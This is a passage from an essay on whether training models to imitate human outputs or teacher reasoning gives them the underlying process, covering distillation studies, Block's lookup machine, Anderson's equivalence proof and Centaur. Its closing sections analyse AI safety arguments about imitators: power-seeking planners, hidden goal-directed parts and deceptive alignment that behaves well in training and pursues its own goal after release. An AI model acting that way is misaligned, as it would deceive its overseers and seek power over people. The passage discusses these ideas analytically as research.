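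Other student models benefited from reasoning that had nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. In some training sets, each maze came with a log of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored it to find the path. In others, the researchers paired each maze with the log of a different maze.

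The model trained on paths alone solved 10.0 per cent of new mazes. The model trained with the right logs solved 79.9 per cent, and the one trained with swapped logs solved 83.3 per cent, although the logs it wrote were never valid for the maze it was solving. In a second pair of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the one trained with swapped logs solved 95.4 per cent of caves from a different generator, while the one trained with the right logs solved 62.1 per cent.

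This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose student model got worse when they inserted steps from other problems. The most likely explanation is that a swapped log is still one complete, orderly search, while the inserted steps came from many different problems and didn't follow from one another. Consistency across examples may also matter. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped logs grew. A model that always sees irrelevant logs can learn to ignore their content, and may still gain from the extra computation it does while writing one. If only some logs are irrelevant, it can't distinguish them from the reliable ones.

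The maze models therefore gained an ability from the examples without learning the procedure that the examples recorded. That matches the objection's central claim, though someone who only wants a path through the maze has no cause to complain. (Whether a model's written reasoning reports its real computation is a separate question.)

### Does the student work harder on harder problems?

Another way to compare teacher and student is by where they spend effort. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues reported that reasoning models write more on the problems that take people longer. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether this still holds after distillation. The first half of their title is a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk.

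They used problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday inference for which de Varda and colleagues had timed human volunteers. For each model, they calculated

r = Corr( log(tokens), log(human time) )

where tokens is the length of the model's reasoning on a problem. A value of 1 means that the two logarithms rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Taking logarithms makes a doubling count equally whether it starts from 100 tokens or 1,000.

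| Models | Correlation with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six students distilled from R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Comparable models without the distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The squared correlation shows that the two measures share about 41 per cent of their variation for R1 and 12 per cent for the students. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the teacher's long-windedness but not its ability to tell when a problem needs more work. They attribute that ability to reinforcement learning, which preserves long chains of thought only if they help to reach right answers. Imitation instead trains the student equally on every token, whether it is filler or part of the crucial step.

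The data don't fully support the explanation for the drop. R1 was the only reasoning model in the comparison that was trained with reinforcement learning, and the difference between it and its students was only just significant (p = 0.044). DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.56, so a model can match people fairly well without R1's training in long reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also say that distillation multiplies the length of a model's reasoning by a fixed factor of about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. They fitted that factor to six averages, one for each student. A fixed factor cannot explain the lower correlation, because multiplying every length by 2.44 adds 0.89 to every logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged. The students must therefore have lengthened their reasoning unevenly.

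A student can also learn, to some extent, to write more on harder problems. The student that Li and colleagues trained on correct solutions wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on an easier mathematics test and 16,000 on a much harder one, up from about 700 and 800 before training.

Reasoning length may not measure effort well. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that limiting R1's reasoning on school mathematics could nearly halve its output without much loss of accuracy. Long questions can also distort comparisons between reasoning length and human response time, because people take longer to read them and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) corrects for this and still finds a match in problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) finds no general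 correspondence between the two in tasks with made-up words.

Even a perfect measure of effort would be a poor guide to ability here, because the students became more accurate while their effort became less like people's. The tasks that are hard for a student may differ from those that are hard for people.

### Telling a new ability from an old one

Distillation might give the student model a new ability, make an existing ability more reliable, or teach it only to sound as if it has the ability. Checking its answers to new questions is usually enough to reveal that the ability is missing, as it was with the models trained to imitate ChatGPT. It is harder to tell whether a real improvement is a new ability or a more reliable existing one.

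The usual way to test whether distillation taught the student a new method is to let the student try each problem many times beforehand. If it succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. If distillation then raises its single-attempt success rate to 80 per cent, the training may only have made the student better at choosing a method it already had.

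Li and colleagues ran this test on several students and found that distillation helped about as much as picking the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Students that gained little from repeated attempts also gained little from distillation. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, solved under 10 per cent of a set of olympiad problems with eight attempts at each, and fine-tuning on good reasoning barely helped it. A student could also hardly have learned arithmetic from the garbled digits. Together, these results suggest that distillation in these experiments mostly brought out abilities from earlier training.

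*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) gives similar evidence. A 14-billion-weight model from the R1 series did worse on a single attempt at competition problems when it skipped its written reasoning, but came close to its performance with full reasoning as the number of attempts grew. The long reasoning evidently helped the model more reliably reach answers it could already find.

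Repeated attempts can mislead in both directions when used to test whether a student model had an ability before training. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99 per cent of the time, so the student could seem to have had an ability it lacked. A student that solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts has a 28 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, so training could get credit for an ability that was already there.

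Training from scratch avoids these difficulties. The maze models had no earlier training, so distillation must have given them whatever ability they gained. PaLM 2 also learned facts that it had never produced in 170 attempts, though it lost others. So distillation can add something new, but it seems to need either a great many examples or a narrow task. DeepSeek's student models, trained on 800,000 examples, may well have gained some new ability too.

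None of these tests shows that the student has acquired the teacher's process. One way to test for this is to set problems that the teacher's process would solve but a substitute might not. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another maze model on genuine A* logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2 per cent of mazes whose logs ran to 4,000 tokens or more. A* solves those longer mazes with more of the same steps. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar length of the text rather than from a faulty search. But nearly half of the model's correct paths on the longer mazes also came with an invalid log, compared with about an eighth in the familiar range.

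## What human outputs reveal about human thought

An A* log records every step of the search, whereas human outputs such as published proofs and news stories contain the result of somebody's thinking but few of the steps. Philosophers and psychologists debated how much behaviour reveals about thought long before anyone trained a language model on human text.

### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

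In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass any such test lasting up to an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which one party's remarks are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

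Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, repeats each one's moves against the other, and looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know the method.

A tester can expose the adding table by asking for a sum outside its range, but can't expose Block's machine with any question asked within the hour. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

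Block's view still allows intelligence to work in non-human ways. Suppose Martians wrote for our journals and traded with us, and psychologists then found that their minds ran on quite different principles from ours. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism rules out only some processes, such as looking up other people's remarks. Someone who objects to behavioural training can likewise accept both Clock and Pizza as ways of adding while rejecting a lookup table.

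Not everybody accepts Block's conclusion about the machine. One objection is that it couldn't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that the programmers could make it imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's way of using language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example doesn't support psychologism.

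McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that we should grant a lookup table like Block's whatever mental states we would grant the program it was computed from. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up software by calculating results in advance and storing them, and an automatic procedure could in principle do this to the whole program, for every possible hour of conversation. This would produce Block's table without anyone having to think up the replies. The lookup routine is trivial, but a comparison with a person should include the table, which stores the results of the original program's computation.

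This is a good reply to the claim that the programmers supplied all the intelligence. It assumes that a program can model a mind, which McDermott thinks must remain an open possibility. It also leaves a practical difference, since the original program, unlike the table, could continue into a second hour. A user who needs that second hour has a reason to care about the process, whatever they think about the table's intelligence.

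### How long a memorised conversation could last

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say would save space, but 50 sentences from the judge would still produce about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

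Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned this into a time limit. People speak about 200 words a minute, and English carries about 5 bits of information per word, so a conversation carries about 16.7 bits a second. After t seconds there are roughly 2 to the power 16.7t conversations to store. A machine with S bits of storage therefore runs out after

t = log₂(S) / 16.7

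seconds. To be generous, Shieber first fills the whole universe with storage, with one bit in every cube whose side is the Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres). The machine lasts 37 seconds. If signals also have to travel between the judge and the storage during the test, the limit is about 27 seconds. It drops to 18 if the storage obeys a result from quantum gravity, under which a region's capacity depends on its surface area and not its volume. A ball of storage a mile in radius, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, lasts less than 6 seconds.

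More hardware hardly helps, because doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds.

Block argues that the machine need only be logically possible. The target was the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. Block also suggests that a smaller table combined with conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored human. Shieber's calculation covers only pure memorising, so it doesn't rule out such a hybrid.

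Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. Block's example works as an argument about what the word "intelligent" means, even if nobody builds it. A developer who watches a real model hold a sensible, unrestricted conversation for an hour wants to know what could be producing it, and can rule out pure memorising because it would need enormous storage. But physical limits don't rule out bad processes that are compact, such as the switching program for addition, which fits in a few lines of code.

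### Matching the answers and matching the algorithm

Psychologists face a version of this problem when they model a person. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two standards for such a model. A model is weakly equivalent to a mind if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also reaches them by the same algorithm. Strong equivalence doesn't require the same hardware, since one program can run on different machines.

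To test for strong equivalence, researchers need evidence beyond the answers, usually response times. Somebody who carries digits should take longer over 47 + 38 than over 42 + 36, which needs no carrying, while a lookup table should take the same time for both. Errors can also help. A person who forgets to carry will say that 47 + 38 is 75, while a person who misremembers a stored answer could give almost any nearby number.

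A deliberate imitation can also match extra measurements such as response times. McDermott points out that Block's table would have to store the timing of every character, or the judge would notice that the table took no longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. So extra measurements rule out some substitutes, but not those designed to match them.

Psychologists once argued about whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract descriptions such as "line 1 meets line 2 at a right angle". John Anderson's *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) showed that we can't tell from behaviour which view is right, because a difference in the processes that work on a representation can always cancel out a difference in the representation itself.

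In the proof, a model has three parts. E encodes what a person sees as an internal representation I, T transforms it, and D turns the result into a response. Now take a rival theory that stores the same information in another form, and let f translate each representation in the first theory into its counterpart in the second. The translation has to be reversible, so that no distinction gets lost, and both directions have to be computable. Give the rival these processes:

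T* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, translate forward with f

D* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply D

If the first model goes from I to T(I), the rival goes from f(I) to f(T(I)). This correspondence holds however many transformations follow, and both models give the same response at the end.

Anderson illustrates this with an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and say whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros, which the mind rotates a little at a time until it is upright. In the propositional theory, the letter is a list of lines and the angles between them, plus the angle of the whole letter, and the mind changes only that last angle, a little at a time. Both models need more steps for a letter that is further from upright, so both predict longer response times. A propositional model that changed the angle in a single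 jump would predict the same time for every tilt. Response times can therefore rule out a propositional representation combined with a single-jump process, but not propositional representations in general.

To match the times, the proof assumes that the rival's basic operations can run faster than the original's if necessary, because the rival translates back and forth at every step. Knowledge of the brain could show that they don't run faster, but nobody had such knowledge in 1978. (In practice, a simpler rival often needs no translating, as with the letter.) Anderson also considered parsimony and efficiency. If people processed verbal and visual information by different laws, or at very different speeds, a theory with a single code for both would become strained. Such evidence might establish how many codes there are, but Anderson thought it would not establish what they are like, "barring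 decisive physiological data".

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support these conclusions. One fallacy Hayes-Roth alleges is the assumption that a reversible translation always connects the states of rival theories. Without such a translation, the proof doesn't apply, and a difference in representation can produce a qualitative difference in performance. Hayes-Roth also denies that a propositional model deserves equal credit merely because somebody can adjust it to fit data that the image model already explained.

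The dispute turned to evidence from the brain, as Anderson's proviso suggested it might. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that choosing between computational models of cognition requires studying the brain processes that carry them out. Imaging studies later found that picturing something activates parts of the visual cortex that are laid out like a map of the visual field. Many researchers took this as support for the picture theory, but Pylyshyn did not.

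This result is less alarming for AI than it may sound. Anderson's rival models behave like the original in every situation, including untested ones, so a developer who only wants the behaviour would lose nothing by getting the wrong model. Anderson welcomes the equivalence and suggests that psychologists aim for a model that predicts behaviour widely, without insisting that it is the only one. A developer should worry more about models that match the intended one in training but behave differently later, though observing their behaviour in the right situation can reveal the difference.

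A more direct worry is that a language model's training text contains little of the evidence psychologists use. Text rarely records how long a writer paused, and editing removes most of the errors. Even psychologists who had data on both pauses and errors could not agree about how people picture a letter.

### An actress who knows your mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk and co-founder of the research institute MIRI, has made two arguments about what models can learn from human words. The first is point 32 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list on MIRI's website of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that "words only trace our real thoughts" and that what lies underneath can't be put into any data set for a model to copy. He infers that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely on imitating human words, unless the system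 is powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". In that case, he argues, it would no longer be thinking in the human way.

The second argument is about that exception. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author picked 101 and 113 and multiplied them to get 11,413. A model reading from left to right sees 11,413 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes had several hundred digits, the author could still multiply them easily, but the model would have no hope of factoring the product. Likewise, a scientist reports an experiment's result after seeing it, while a model has to predict the result from the description of the method.

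Human mistakes show the same asymmetry. A person makes an error without trying to, but a model needs to know which errors that person tends to make in order to predict it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, errors included, but need not be error-prone herself. On this view, a model that writes exactly like a careless person may not be careless.

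Yudkowsky supports this by paraphrasing Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever has elsewhere used the example of a detective novel that ends just before the culprit's name, where predicting the name well means working out who did it.

People often quote Sutskever's view in reply to the objection to behavioural training, and it is the best reply. Yudkowsky accepts it but draws a different conclusion, because a model can represent a process without using that process itself. In his example, someone can predict how a flint axe will chip without behaving like flint. Block's more extreme example is a computer that simulates every particle in a philosopher's body and so produces whatever the philosopher would say. Block tentatively concludes that the computer isn't doing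 philosophy, even though it models the causes of the behaviour completely.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the model has to predict. A model has to add somehow to predict the answer to a new sum, and it has to weigh the clues, or do something that works as well, to predict the culprit in a new novel. But it can predict what a frightened or spiteful character will say without having either feeling, and it can predict an honest person's answers without caring about honesty. Sutskever's argument therefore gives good reason to think that a model that predicts people well has much of their ability, but little reason to think it shares their motives.

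It also describes a limit that a real model may not come close to. Block's machine would predict perfectly well without modelling any causes, but its size rules it out. A model that can't store everything has to find regularities, but these may not be the true causes. The transformer with a long context predicted planetary motion more accurately by fitting ellipses than its rival did by using forces. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 closely fits the actress comparison. The Othello networks, which kept track of the board, are the best example supporting Sutskever's view.

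Yudkowsky also argues that predicting text is harder than "being an actual human", so it would be surprising if models thought as humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agrees that text prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but considers this step confused. Human brains also predict, in their case what they will sense next, and that task has no ceiling either. Doing it perfectly would require understanding everything that can affect the senses, including the physics behind a particle detector's readings. Comparing a perfect text predictor with an ordinary human therefore means comparing perfect performance of one task with mediocre performance of the other. Kulveit thinks models differ from people in the data they predict, their design and the limits on their resources.

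Yudkowsky replied that the passage meant only that the task has room for more than human ability. Read that way, the passage is true, but it no longer shows that models should be expected to think differently from people. One of the essay's reviewers observed that this conclusion depends mostly on whether the tasks are different, and hardly at all on which is harder. The tasks are plainly different, since people don't read trillions of words, and a model has a fixed number of steps to predict each token of a text that its author may have spent days on. So models may well think differently from people, though not because their task is harder.

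The essay described GPT-4 as not as smart as a human in many ways, but the leading systems of 2026 outdo human experts on some problems in mathematics and programming. This shows that a model trained on human text can surpass the people who wrote it. But their performance is poor evidence about what prediction alone can do, because developers also train these systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a right answer whether or not any human could have found it. For the same reason, it doesn't refute point 32, which concerns systems trained entirely on imitation.

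### A model trained on 160 psychology experiments

In psychology experiments, researchers choose the situations so that people's responses will reveal something about how they think. Most human text was not written for that purpose. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built using data from psychology experiments.

Binz and colleagues rewrote 160 experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what one participant saw and chose on every trial. The experiments include gambling tasks, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. They left the original weights unchanged and trained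 additional ones, equal to about 0.15 per cent of the total. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so training did not reward predicting the instructions.

Centaur's average loss per response was about 0.44 on participants held back from training, compared with about 0.58 for untuned Llama and 0.56 for the models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of 64 per cent, while the others gave it 56 or 57 per cent.

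Predicting new participants' behaviour in familiar experiments is a weak test of whether a model has captured how people think, for the same reason that held-back sums below 100 don't expose the switching program. Binz and colleagues therefore ran three tests, each further from the training data. They changed the story of a familiar decision task from spaceships to magic carpets. They gave Centaur a game with three options, when it had trained only on versions with two. Finally, they tried logical reasoning problems, which were missing from the training data altogether. Centaur predicted people's responses better than untuned Llama in all three.

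They also tested how well a simple linear formula could predict people's brain activity, recorded in scans during a decision task, from a model's internal state. Centaur's internal state gave better predictions than Llama's, although Centaur's training had included no brain data.

That result shows that the network contains information about the brain's activity in an easily readable form. This suggests strong equivalence but doesn't establish it, because a linear formula that reads out the circle of numbers would work on both the Clock and Pizza networks, even though they add differently.

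Critics soon tested Centaur where a human mind would reach its limits. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), gave it a short-term memory test on which people typically recall about seven digits. Centaur recalled up to 256. When prompted, it also gave reaction times of 1 millisecond, much less than a signal needs to travel from the eye to the hand.

A transformer can look back at every digit in its context, so it remembers long lists easily and has to learn to forget. If the training data seldom contained lists far beyond human capacity, training did little to penalise a model that forgot at eight digits for the wrong reasons and did not forget at all at 200. This is ordinary underdetermination, and it is fairly damaging to the claim that Centaur captures human cognition, because limited memory is among the best-established facts about human thinking.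 It is less damaging to the narrower claim that Centaur predicts people's choices in experiments like those it trained on.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions instead, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). Some versions removed the instructions, or everything except the participant's choices. Another replaced the instructions with an order to give one particular letter every time. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it was making some use of that text. But on some tasks it still beat the psychologists' models when the explanation of the task was missing or misleading. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies heavily on statistical patterns in the choices and has a limited understanding of the instructions.

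The result with missing text is more informative. People repeat themselves, alternate and drift towards one option, and a model that has learned these habits can predict much of their behaviour without knowing what the options are. The result with the misleading instruction is harder to interpret. Centaur predicts the next entry in a transcript, and the earlier entries showed a participant ignoring the instruction, so a good model should predict that the participant will keep ignoring it. Looking only at the first choice would be a cleaner test, because the transcript contains no behaviour at that point.

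If Centaur could stand in for a participant, researchers could try out experiments without recruiting anybody. In the main comparison, Centaur predicts each choice after seeing what the person did on all the earlier trials. A simulated participant has only its own earlier choices, so errors can build up, as they do for a cloned driver. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations on a few tasks and found that the results looked human. Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), agreed that Centaur predicts well, but found that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from people's.

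Binz and colleagues partly answer the complaint that Centaur has no theory by using it to find one. On a task in which people choose between products by reading expert ratings, they looked for responses that Centaur predicted well and a simple psychological model predicted badly. In these cases, people behave predictably for a reason the simple model has missed. By studying them, the researchers found a better model that was still short enough to read and predicted people about as well as Centaur did. For this purpose, Centaur only has to show how much of people's behaviour remains to be explained. It doesn't have to think like a person, so the memory test is not an objection to this use.

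The tests show that Centaur generalises somewhat beyond its data, which a table could not do, but that its process lacks some of the most basic human limits. More experiments of the same kind would probably improve its predictions faster than they would remove that difference. Experiments that push people past the point where they fail would be more useful, because the human process and its substitutes produce different results there.

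### Can anyone learn human behaviour from data?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that developers won't match even human outputs. Their paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) offers a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the required computation grows too fast for any realistic machine.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples of situations and human behaviour and may use any learning method she likes. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, which picks an acceptable behaviour slightly more often than chance:

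Pr[ A(s) is acceptable in s ] ≥ (acceptable behaviours in s) / (all behaviours) + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, and ε(n) is a small margin, which may shrink as n grows but not too quickly. If 10 out of 1,000 possible remarks would be acceptable, a remark picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being acceptable, and she only has to do slightly better than that. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so proving that even this is out of reach would be a strong result.

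The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem in which an algorithm is given a source of examples and must decide whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no program of reasonable size predicts them better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A standard assumption is that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, solves all the problems in a large class called NP. Under that assumption, no fast algorithm solves this problem either. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could apply it to the source and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true, and if it didn't, the second would be. Her method would therefore solve the problem quickly, so under the assumption it can't exist.

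Michael Guerzhoy gives the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The intractability proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on any source of examples, including those that make the decision problem hard, and these may look nothing like human behaviour. The proof rules out a fast method that learns everything learnable, but a developer needs only one that learns from people. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to define precisely what distinguishes human behaviour from other data and account for learning systems' inductive biases, which may happen to suit that behaviour.

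This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Problems that are intractable in the worst case are often manageable in the cases people care about, which is why airlines can draw up timetables although scheduling is hard in general. People learn much of their behaviour from other people within a few decades, so it presumably has a good deal of structure that a learner can find. Centaur's success on new participants and altered tasks can't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become longer and more complex, but it shows that human behaviour is predictable enough for a learning method to make some progress.

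A repaired proof would not strengthen the objection to behavioural training either. The objection concerns models whose outputs look right, but if nobody could learn human-like behaviour from data, models would keep producing outputs that people can see are wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues come closer to the objection when they argue separately that even a system that behaved like a person would not thereby be a model of human cognition, since different processes can produce the same behaviour. That argument does not depend on a theorem about learning, so the flaw in the proof does not affect it.

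## Whether copying humans would give a safe system

If developers could build a model that closely copied human behaviour but worked quite differently inside, the difference might not matter if the aim were only to avoid a catastrophe. No human has ever taken control of the whole world and let humanity die out, so a close enough copy of a person presumably wouldn't either.

### An imitator that took over would be a bad imitator

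Cohen and Hutter published a detailed defence of this argument in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. If a system trained to imitate people did both, it would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a real person. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so it very probably wouldn't do either. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise needs a rigorous argument for every step.

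The argument that imitating humans is safe doesn't depend on which process produces the imitator's behaviour, but it covers only imitation. Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term could well cause extinction, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. Developers train today's assistants with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't extend to them.

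A good average match still leaves some room for rare disasters. Take an act that people never commit, and let δ be the divergence KL(human‖model) over a whole run of behaviour. The model's chance of committing the act during a run is then at most

1 − exp(−δ)

If δ is 0.01, the ceiling is about 1 per cent. But divergence adds up over a run, so 1,000 actions with a divergence of 0.001 each give a δ of 1 and a ceiling of 63 per cent. The real chance should be far lower, because most of an imitator's errors will be harmless, such as an odd choice of word. An inexact copy is therefore enough for Cohen and Hutter, as long as its errors aren't concentrated in catastrophic acts. Their critics need to give a reason to expect that concentration.

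### Copying the planning without its limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suggests a reason why copying humans might not give a safe system. Defenders of behavioural training often claim that a flexible model that favours simple explanations should come to approximate the process behind human decisions, which includes planning. Krueger starts from this claim. But the approximation won't be exact, so the model might plan towards a slightly different goal, or plan better than people do. Such a planner would probably seek money, influence and other things that help with almost any goal.

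In Krueger's example, a system copies a person who plans only a certain distance ahead, but it infers the planning without the limit. Suppose a manager looks 30 days ahead and considers a scheme that takes 40 hours of work and then saves an hour a day permanently. The scheme would save at most 30 hours in that time, so the manager rejects it. A planner without the limit would adopt it, along with many other schemes whose benefits come later, and gaining power is often such a scheme.

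With the adding programs, the worry was that a model could match the answers without using the same process. Here the model has recovered most of the process but lacks the part that made it safe. Krueger makes this argument tentatively, accepting that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that developers could choose models that can't plan.

Cohen and Hutter restate the argument as four claims before they answer it:

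1. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would".
2. Some of the human actions in the data will fit the simpler rule.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will therefore achieve X as well as possible, and not as a person would.
4. The best way to achieve X usually involves taking control of humanity, so as to put every resource into X.

One argument that copying humans would be safe is that it would be odd for a system to be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell a human plan from an optimal one. The same argument fails for a reinforcement learner, which might know what people want but get its reward for something else. An imitator's training, however, penalises it for confusing human plans with optimal ones.

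They also deny that the imitator would switch to optimal planning even if every recorded action in some situation happened to be optimal. A predictor has to account for all its data, and "people act like people" is a simpler account than "people act like people, except in situations A, B and C, where they plan perfectly". This argument wouldn't apply to a data set containing only optimal actions, but nobody could put one together, since people can't generally recognise which actions are optimal.

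They also deny that any human actions fit the simpler rule. If optimal planning means taking over the world just to be sure of success, no human has ever planned optimally. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is working hard, but isn't trying to seize the world's resources. They say Krueger takes optimal planning to mean ordinary competence when comparing the rule with the data, but world domination when predicting what the imitator will do.

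Finally, they consider whether a messy learning system might learn the wrong explanation because it is only a small change away from the right one. Training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, regardless of how well similar explanations fit, so if a small change would improve the fit, an advanced system will probably make it.

This argument is convincing against a planner that would grab power at every opportunity. By the earlier formula, training favours the intended process when N × q × e is greater than K. If the human limit on planning takes 50 units of information to specify, and ignoring it adds 5 units of loss on each choice that exposes the difference, more than ten such choices are enough. Human records contain far more than ten cases of someone passing up money or influence.

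The argument that copying humans would give a safe system is less convincing against the possibility of a planner with boundless aims that behaves normally because an attempt to take over would fail. People have never taken over the world partly because they couldn't, and the training data has no example of an ordinary person who could easily have done it and declined. The data would still be some evidence against such a planner, which should hoard more money and influence than most people do, but this evidence is weaker. Training also doesn't weigh explanations ideally. A network might learn that people plan before it learns how narrowly they plan, and developers who released it at that stage would have a planner without the usual limits.

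Krueger's argument requires an imitator that is good enough to reproduce human planning but not its limits. Cohen and Hutter's argument requires the imitator to be accurate about human ambition, but about little else. Their case is strongest for very good imitators. A very poor imitator probably couldn't take over anything, so the doubtful cases are imitators of intermediate quality.

### Hidden agents, demons and stories

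Cohen and Hutter also answer five other arguments, three of which suppose that a goal-directed part forms inside the imitator and controls its outputs. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor needs some part that decides where to direct attention, and that this part could best improve accuracy by taking over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only ever affected the computation around it. They argue that a model in which those choices affect only that computation fits all the part's experience and is simpler than one that includes the outside world, so the part has no reason to plan to influence the outside world.

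In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a model that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain that kind of reasoning. He said this reasoning would then lead to the conclusion that controlling people is useful. Cohen and Hutter answer that producing a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. A model can work out which emails a simulated factory manager would send without sending any.

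The last of the three is deceptive alignment, adapted from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. A part of the network with its own goal imitates people well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that the part would come to believe it will exist after the next update. They also point out that during training it only has to approve the output of whatever part computes the human's behaviour. Something much simpler could do that, so training should replace the deceptive part. They admit that this second reply depends on the network's design. The first reply looks weak for language models, whose training text includes many descriptions of how developers train and release language models.

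Christiano argues that a predictor might take seriously the idea that its data come from intelligent beings in another world, who broadcast human behaviour and will insert a well-timed mistake to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings add nothing to the explanation, because whatever range of worlds they would choose from, it is simpler to suppose that the data come from that range directly.

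In a story by Gwern Branwen, a text imitator comes to believe it is writing the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues the text accordingly. But the human author of such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of that author would describe a takeover without containing a plan that works.

### People keep learning

A more practical objection is that a pure imitator would be too limited to compete. Somebody who studies a new subject for six months gains new abilities because their brain changes, whereas an imitator's weights stay fixed once training ends. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that fixed weights can't imitate a process that works by changing its own weights over millions of steps.

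Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a language model's training text. They then put several textbooks on the subject in the model's prompt and ask questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can build only a limited number of new ideas on one another before it has to output a token. It processes the next token with the same weights, so the textbooks are no easier to interpret than before.

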